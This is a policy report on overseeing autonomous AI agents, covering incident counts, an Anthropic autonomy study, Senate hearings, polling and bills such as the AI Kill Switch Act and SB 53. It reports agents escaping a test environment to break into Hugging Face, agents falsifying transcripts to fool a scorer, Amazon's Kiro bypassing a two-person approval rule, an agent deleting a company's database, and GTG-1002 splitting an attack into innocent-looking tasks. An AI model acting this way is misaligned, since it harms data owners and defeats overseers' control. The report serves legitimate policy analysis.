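- 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 0.8% seemed impossible to undo.

The 73% is the share of actions that showed some sign of human involvement, not the share that somebody approved, as people often assume. A person may have set the task, or merely written a message that the agent was processing. Anthropic's own checks found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the figure as an upper bound. But the figure can also miss supervision, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

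The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because whether an action can be undone depends on the system it runs on. The command that deleted PocketOS's data was irreversible for Railway's customers until late April, but the same command can now be reversed for 48 hours. Judging each action by itself also misses harm that builds up over a sequence, which GTG-1002 exploited by giving Claude one innocent-looking task at a time.

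Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own product. The software asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping, and half of turns last less than about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

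People supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision is most desirable. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and gains from less friction, but its argument is good, because people who have to approve everything may start approving actions without checking them.

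The study doesn't address how watching and interrupting can fail when an agent acts quickly. It works for an agent that spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but even someone watching the screen could not have interrupted the PocketOS agent in nine seconds. An irreversible action needs approval beforehand or a delay afterwards. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, asking only about irreversible actions would mean about eight requests per thousand actions, which seems bearable. In the Texas A&M rebuilds, the five models caused no harm when a user had to confirm actions, but that user was simulated, approved only what the task called for and never tired of being asked.

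Whoever deploys the agent chooses between these arrangements, and that choice can matter as much as the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents and found the same 12 kinds of failure at low and high autonomy. The incidents differed in whether anyone could see, stop or undo the failure. In 2025, for example, Amazon's agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service were not running the agent, so they could not interrupt it.

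### Why the incident counts disagree

Several groups now count incidents involving agents, and their totals differ by a factor of eight or more. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists many kinds of public disclosures, including weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was harmed. The largest total comes from an observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers argue in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) that tests may provoke behaviour that never occurs in real use, so they look for cases in users' online posts. Eastern Eye (2026) reports the observatory's figure for this year.

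| Who counted | What they counted | Total | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Texas A&M) | Incidents first reported from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent's own action led to harm or to an attacker's success | 199, of which 72 did harm in the wild | AI agents searched the web and checked reports against the most detailed source |
| Kumar and colleagues | Disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026 | 487; in 336 a generative AI agent acted, and 81 of those did real harm | Searches of 17 kinds of source, with a human check of every record |
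| Wang and colleagues (Carnegie Mellon) | Failures between people and deployed agents, up to June 2026 | 695 | Two public databases of AI incidents |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | "Loss-of-control" incidents in 2026 | More than 1,600 | Users' posts on X, mostly by software developers |

These totals can't be converted into failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The broadest definitions also include systems that few people would call agents today. One of the Carnegie Mellon group's examples is the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023.

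The Texas A&M count is the most useful for judging deployed agents, because it separates harm in the wild from demonstrations and tests. Of the 72 cases in the wild, 62 had no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. Of the 89 attacks that security researchers demonstrated on products, 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Only two of the 72 cases in the wild involved prompt injection. Defences against it are worth having, but they wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS incident.

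Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Some of them come from companies' tests, and companies searched much harder for incidents in tests after July. Growth in use probably also explains a good part of the rise, though nobody has the figures to say how much. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. According to a later study by Anthropic, the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

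In Kumar and colleagues' registry, real harm occurred in 8% of the cases where an agent needed approval and in 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. The gap reflects how the cases came to light, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as an effect of autonomy. Almost all the cases involving agents that needed approval were weaknesses that researchers had reported or demonstrated, and these rarely hurt anyone. Only two came from an attack in the wild or a spontaneous failure, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents.

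Some reports of damage by agents are wrong. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent for the loss of a finished television season. The Texas A&M group found that the broadcaster had investigated and attributed the loss to human error. A month later the site repeated the story in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That article's main case has a named victim, William Baude of the University of Chicago, who asked Claude to update some page numbers and came back from lunch to find a year of lecture notes gone. He recovered them from Dropbox. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a less lucky developer, who lost 48,218 files in September and had no remote backup, but the story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

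The observatory probably misses some incidents too. It includes only problems that people notice, think matter and post about on X, and a company that loses data has good reason not to post about it.

### What deployed agents add to the threshold claim

Incidents with deployed agents are stronger evidence than tests that autonomous action does real harm. The agent at PocketOS was a product in normal use, on a routine task, with its instructions in place, so the harm was not the result of an unusual experiment. The case also supports the premise that existing safeguards rely on a person being behind each act. Abdelwahab acknowledges this about Railway's system, which executed any command with a valid token on the assumption that the sender knew why they were sending it.

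These incidents are weaker evidence of a change in kind. A customer deleted the wrong volume in April without an agent's help, and a careless contractor could have caused most of the losses described here. The damage usually fell on systems that the agent's owner had given it access to, and backups often limited it. Little of this resembles hundreds of agents joining an attack on a stranger. The harm is more certain than in the test cases but much more ordinary. Anyone who cites deployed agents as evidence that a threshold has been crossed has to explain why an agent deleting a database is a new kind of harm.

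For routine errors, ordinary law seems the right place to start. PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had commercial dealings with one another, and at least PocketOS and Railway could have prevented the loss cheaply. Contract, negligence and data security rules exist to settle who should have prevented such a loss and who pays for it. A regulator could require recovery periods and separate backups without defining autonomy, and the rule would also protect people from human engineers' mistakes.

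Ordinary law has a gap, though, because thousands of companies can use the same model at once. An employee's misreading of a configuration file affects one office, but a model that tends to make that mistake can repeat it wherever it processes a similar file. The Texas A&M rebuilds suggest that such tendencies persist across several companies' models. This resembles a defect in a mass-produced part, such as a car's brakes. Regulators usually deal with those defects by making manufacturers report failures, so that other customers can learn about them. At present, customers of AI agents mostly have to rely on each other's public complaints.

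## How much attention lawmakers and voters gave to autonomous AI after July 2026

Anyone who thinks policymakers should give autonomous AI more attention needs to know how much they already give it. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he calls focusing events. These are sudden, rare events that harm a place or group or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Officials therefore have little time to decide what such an event means before the public hears of it, and campaigners can use it to push their issue up the agenda.

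In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which people discover a problem, become alarmed, and are eager to solve it. Once they learn what a solution would cost, their interest fades as they get discouraged or bored, or as another problem comes along. But he noted that institutions founded while interest is high often outlive it.

The break-in at Hugging Face was sudden and rare, and arguably a sign of greater harm to come, but it injured nobody. News of it came out in stages between mid-July and late August, and the Medicare case followed in September. News that arrives this slowly probably shocks people less, but it also gives them less time to lose interest between reports.

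How much of their limited time lawmakers give an issue, in hearings for example, is better evidence of their attention than whether they are concerned about it. For voters, the better evidence is how they rank the issue against others, because many people worry about things that never affect how they vote.

### From the disclosure to a Senate hearing

On 30 July, Branch (2026) complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that Congress had not yet responded to the break-in with significant oversight. He works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted immediate hearings.

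House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August to ask how the agents had got out and how the companies had monitored them. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counts 29 signatures on one letter and 22 on the other. Her article also refers to 51 House Democrats, but a member could have signed both letters, so between 29 and 51 of the chamber's 435 members signed. Democrats were in the minority, so they could call for hearings but couldn't schedule them.

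Much more happened in the second week of September and the days after it. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and news came out that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was investigating the break-in. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models. Three days later, ten representatives, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes them calling the incidents "warning shots". On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding safety standards in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories.

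Speaker Mike Johnson then started the House's recess a day early, and it lasted until after the midterm elections. He had already said that Congress was less qualified than the industry to write rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

Hawley's Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. The subcommittee normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so it was not a prominent venue. But the hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", was specifically about agents.

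Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days. Agents act so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail, and companies use other AI systems to watch them. This directly supports the premise that oversight no longer works if it relies on a person approving each act. Painter asked for more public information about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and what has gone wrong. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that several senators backed him on incident reporting.

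LaCasse describes the other testimony in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, predicted swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent researchers to have the same access as a company's employees. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said the attack exposed gaps in the laws against hacking.

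Hawley kept returning to who should pay when an AI agent does damage, and he and his Democratic colleague Chris Murphy planned a bill on the subject. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

After the Australian government tabled its messages about the Medicare intrusion in November, parliament could see more of the records than the American representatives, who had only been able to write to the companies and ask. This probably has more to do with the victim than with how much either legislature cared, because an intrusion into a government website leaves government records. The Australian papers also drew attention mostly to slow notification, which would have been a scandal even if a person had done the hacking.

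### What moved the lawmakers

The August letters came before the resignation and before Amodei's appeal. The incidents alone were therefore enough to move a few dozen Democrats.

It is harder to say why Republicans joined in September. By then they had both the outside investigators' report and the warnings from inside the companies, but Congress is also usually away in August, which may explain the timing. The ten representatives relied heavily on the investigators. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* says their letter cited the outside review of the break-in and the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. When Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who led the letter, released it, he also mentioned growing warnings from company leaders and researchers.

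Outsiders can only speculate about what prompted the letters, because people who write such letters choose the reasons they think will persuade. But the dates and the letters are consistent with the idea that the incidents provided the evidence and the warnings made September feel like the time to use it.

Company leaders' warnings also made some lawmakers suspicious. At the hearing, Hawley complained that executives say their product is out of control and then immediately deny responsibility for it. He accused them of wanting to write the rules themselves and seeking an exemption from antitrust law. He wasn't sure that AI would lead to human extinction, but he was deeply concerned about attacks by agents, so the incidents seem to have influenced him, at least, more than the forecasts did.

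### What voters said about agents

Several polls in September and October touched on autonomy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* each covered both AI acting on its own and people misusing it. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about human control (reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about hacking, among other risks (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The table follows the wording of each question as closely as the published accounts allow.

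| Poll | What it asked | What people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Which is more concerning: "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" | Use by humans 52%, autonomous agents 33%, no harm (volunteered) 2%, no opinion 12% |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people, and whether people will misuse them | Most worry about models acting on their own; more worry about misuse |
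| AP-NORC, September, in the Los Angeles Times | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 8 in 10 said "extremely" or "very"; about as many said so of protecting workers |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH | Whether the growth of AI brings a "high risk" of various outcomes | AI hacking secure computer systems 73%, loss of many jobs 65%, human extinction 33% |

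Quinnipiac's question is the most useful for judging priorities because respondents had to choose, and they chose human misuse over autonomous agents by a wide margin. The third who chose autonomous agents are still a large group, but a far smaller one than the 8 in 10 who want AI kept under human control. The larger figure is a weaker guide to priorities because respondents can call control important and say the same about jobs and the environment.

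The 73% who see a high risk of hacking could be thinking of either a criminal who uses AI to rob a bank or an agent that attacks on its own, so their answer isn't necessarily a response to the break-ins. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster says that voters asked whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more leaned towards the economy.

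People were also uneasy about AI before July. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll that ended on 3 June, in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. Asking the same people the same questions again would test whether July changed voters' priorities.

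The nearest available comparisons show little change:

- Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%.
- YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. AP-NORC's figure for September was 64%. The two pollsters asked in different ways, so this doesn't show a fall, but it certainly doesn't show a rise.
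- Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 people in the September sample, a change of three points could easily be chance.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had also followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). So the warnings reached most people, but public opinion of AI was already poor and didn't get much worse.

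### What the midterm elections can show

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It says voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI, and cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

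The exact figure was 56%, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, which describes the item as "AI and data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, divide the 56% into 23% who called it crucial and 33% who called it a major factor, but they say the question was only about data centres. CBS News got a similar result in its own exit poll and refers to "AI data centers". Whichever description is closest to what voters read, the answers would not distinguish voters angry about an electricity bill from those afraid of runaway agents.

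Other evidence suggests that the first kind of voter was more common. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and had them explain their opposition in their own words. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), they report that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry itself, presumably including people who distrust it for reasons other than autonomy.

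Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for a wider fear of AI. This objection is reasonable, because data centres are one of the few visible parts of the industry and voters can't hold a referendum on a language model. But the fears he listed were about job losses and higher energy costs, and he didn't mention agents.

The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, rather than AI, led voters' priorities shortly before the 2026 midterms, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that over half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most crucial issue. The results give the new Congress good reason to act on data centres, but they are very weak evidence that voters want it to address autonomous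 agents first.

### Chips, a scandal and jobs

Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use. In late October, Congress was already arguing about which of them China should be able to buy, but few people outside the industry had a view. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang admitted to an affair with her, resigned on 12 November, and got his job back 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board.

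Huang appeared at two hearings, one private and one public, within about five weeks of the first report of the Nvidia story. The September hearing on the agents' break-in took twice as long to happen, partly because lawmakers were back in Washington by late November for the Nvidia story. That story also involved a famous man, a suspected spy and a fall in market value of roughly a trillion dollars, which were more likely to attract attention than the break-in's package service and disputed scorer.

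Although the scandal took some attention away from AI safety, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also used it to argue that technology executives can't police themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That argument applies to OpenAI too. But lawmakers who focus first on Nvidia will naturally turn to export controls, which don't keep an agent inside its sandbox.

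Concern about jobs also competes with autonomous AI for attention, and polling shows that it has grown. The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

### The new caucus and the next Congress

On 19 November, George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members who share an interest. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, notes that seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation. Counting the three co-chairs, eight of its 29 members were Republicans.

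The incidents influenced how the founders presented the caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents as reasons for Congress to learn more. It says Anthropic's models escaped their test environments, which isn't quite right, because someone had mistakenly left those environments connected to the internet.

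Many of the caucus's members were already interested. Six of the ten representatives who signed the September letter joined, as did Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, who had led the August letter to OpenAI. The caucus is therefore better evidence that a committed group has organised than that concern has spread through the House.

The caucus's founders plan to have developers, outside experts and officials brief members whenever a serious incident occurs. If Downs is right that interest fades, these briefings may still preserve some of it. But a caucus can't pass a bill or issue a subpoena, so its members need the committees to act.

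By early December, interest showed little sign of fading. The Associated Press found that lawmakers were circulating several bills and drafts but hadn't agreed on what a final law should contain. A new group called Irreplaceable had just launched a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development. But five months is a short test of Downs's theory, particularly when companies kept disclosing new incidents. Congress also hadn't yet passed a law that would make people feel the burdens of regulation, and Downs expects enthusiasm to cool once they do.

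Democrats and their allies have promised a great deal of oversight for 2027. Lau and colleagues list the Nvidia affair, chip exports and surveillance by federal agencies alongside AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader on 1 December after a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he wants one. Without a dedicated committee, agent incidents will have to compete with everything else on that list for the attention of chairs who each have jurisdiction over only part of the problem.

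## What bills and laws make oversight depend on

A legal trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply. It can be how much computing power a developer used, how much the developer earns, what people use its system for, what harm the system did, or how autonomously the system acts. Very few of the AI laws and bills that existed by late 2026 use autonomy as the trigger. Most use the size of the model or the developer, and autonomy appears only in their definitions of the harms and incidents they cover.

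| Instrument | Legal trigger | Main duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Computing power worth over $100 million to develop the system, and at least $500 million in yearly revenue from it | Be able to shut the system down; report certain incidents within 15 days | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, with heavier duties for companies that earn and spend more | Publish safety information; report incidents within 72 hours; accept outside audits | Introduced 23 July; in committee |
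| Stop Rogue AI Act (US House) | None for companies | A federal agency writes guidance on managing agents | Introduced in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Hacking by an agent, plus recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards | Pay for the damage or face prosecution | Announced 1 October |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
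| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as California's | Publish safety information; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general models | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | An organisation's decision to use agents | None; advice on limits, approvals and monitoring | Published January 2026 |

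On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the four federal bills as proposals. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The states have moved faster. Illinois has its own frontier-safety law, SB 315, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors group with the California and New York acts. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more AI safety bills in September. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to keep an off-switch, a requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

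### The kill switch bill and its exception for testing

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu gives a reason very close to the threshold claim: "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions." But the bill covers systems based on how much they cost and earn, regardless of whether they take actions or only answer questions.

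Companies would have to be able to stop a covered system from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities.

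The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives autonomy much more weight when it defines these incidents. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The others require no harm, and include a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

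However, none of these counts as an incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. Lieu's office cites the break-in as a problem the bill addresses, but on a plain reading the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it or given the Secretary power to order anything.

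The bill could be read more narrowly, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing penalties of millions of dollars a day would argue that a benchmark qualifies. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was in training, which arguably isn't testing. The bill might therefore cover that intrusion but not the far larger one.

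The most likely explanation is that the bill was drafted before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before the disclosure. Congress could easily fix the bill by limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

Another gap is harder to close. Rep. Ted Lieu says on a page from his office that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines, where the developers can't switch them off.

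### The FRONTIER Act and how it changed

The FRONTIER Act is much broader. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by then, according to Crowell & Moring.

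Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed assessor that could ask for unredacted records at any time.

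The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a Commerce official raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing power. A model that falls below the thresholds in 2028 could be more capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. This power would cover a model like the one OpenAI was testing in July, which it had never put on sale. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses earlier, instead of "only once a catastrophe is imminent". The power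 to act earlier would have been more useful in June, when OpenAI's staff were deciding whether to let a run continue.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, courts might have to decide how much of Homeland Security's shutdown power remained.

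The bill would also override state law. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI models for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower, covering state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, and Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date. It targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the federal definition of an incident would matter a great deal.

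### Bills with agents in the title

The Stop Rogue AI Act, written by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is the federal bill that deals most directly with agents in everyday use. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards and good practice for using agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, published by Gottheimer's office, says the guidance would help organisations keep an up-to-date list of the agents on their systems and check who built and runs each one.

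Gottheimer says in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". That is an exaggeration, because drivers must have a licence, whereas the sponsors describe guidance for organisations and mention no penalty for ignoring it. Good guidance might still have helped PocketOS, whose founder didn't know what his access token could do. It would have done less for Hugging Face, since nobody can keep a list of agents that break in from outside.

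Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let verified agents use major online platforms on consumers' behalf. The bill is largely about that access, although its title sounds the most relevant to overseeing AI systems that act on their own. When Warner introduced it on 21 July, he cited the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, bases oversight on what an AI system can do. It would bar the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring say its definition includes a system's ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have got into secured systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Anthropic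 both say their models are speeding up AI research. The definition could therefore cover existing systems that few people would call superintelligent, depending on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

### Whether California's law required a report

California's SB 53 was in force in July, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, which was similar in scale, very likely exceeded that threshold. A developer must report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

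| What the clause covers | What happened in July | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or changing or copying them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known access to a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human supervision, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
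| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified records of what they had done | Arguable |

The second clause refers to autonomy. According to CounselStack's copy of the California code, a catastrophic risk can arise from a cyberattack carried out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or from a model evading its developer's control. The break-in fits both descriptions, but it does not count as a catastrophic risk because the code also requires a risk of harm on a very large scale, and the harm to Hugging Face was small.

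The agents clearly used deception when they falsified their transcripts. The fourth clause doesn't apply to deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI probably couldn't rely on this exception, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking and the agents faked the record without being told to.

OpenAI's lawyers would have two better arguments. The first is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which grades an agent's work rather than controlling or monitoring the agent. The agents thought the scorer would check how they got their answers, which sounds more like monitoring, but OpenAI had never set up that check, so there was arguably no monitoring to subvert. The second is that faking test results doesn't show a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Against this, the same agents had taken administrative control of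 another company's servers, and one held a key that could have deleted some of them.

OpenAI probably didn't have to report the break-in to California, though a cautious lawyer would have told it to file anyway. The deadline would also have been uncertain. If the 15 days began on 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, a report would have been due by 4 August. But if the deception was what made the break-in reportable, the 15 days might have begun only when somebody found the falsified transcripts.

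The gap did little damage in this case because OpenAI told the public within a day or so. It matters more for less public incidents. Nobody was hurt when an agent got into the Medicare portal, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report of that either. OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government.

New York's RAISE Act came closer in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That describes what happened in July rather well. But later amendments made the act much more like California's, and it wasn't in force in July anyway.

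The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report. Its list of critical safety incidents is similar to California's but drops the condition that somebody must be hurt, so "loss of control" of a model is enough. A developer would have 72 hours to report after it had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, the day the bill was introduced.

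The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI might have had to report much earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet against the rules. If that counted as loss of control, the report would have been due by the end of May, six weeks before the break-in. An official who read it could have asked what OpenAI was doing about the package service, which no outsider asked at the time.

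The disadvantage is that there would be a lot of reports. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a long list of possible incidents to examine, and a company that risks a fine of $1 million a day will report anything doubtful. The Commerce Department would need either a narrower definition of "incident" or a large staff to review them.

### The European duty

The EU AI Act's first definition, in Article 3, describes an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This covers almost everything, from a spam filter to a swarm of hacking agents, so it doesn't help a regulator decide what to oversee first.

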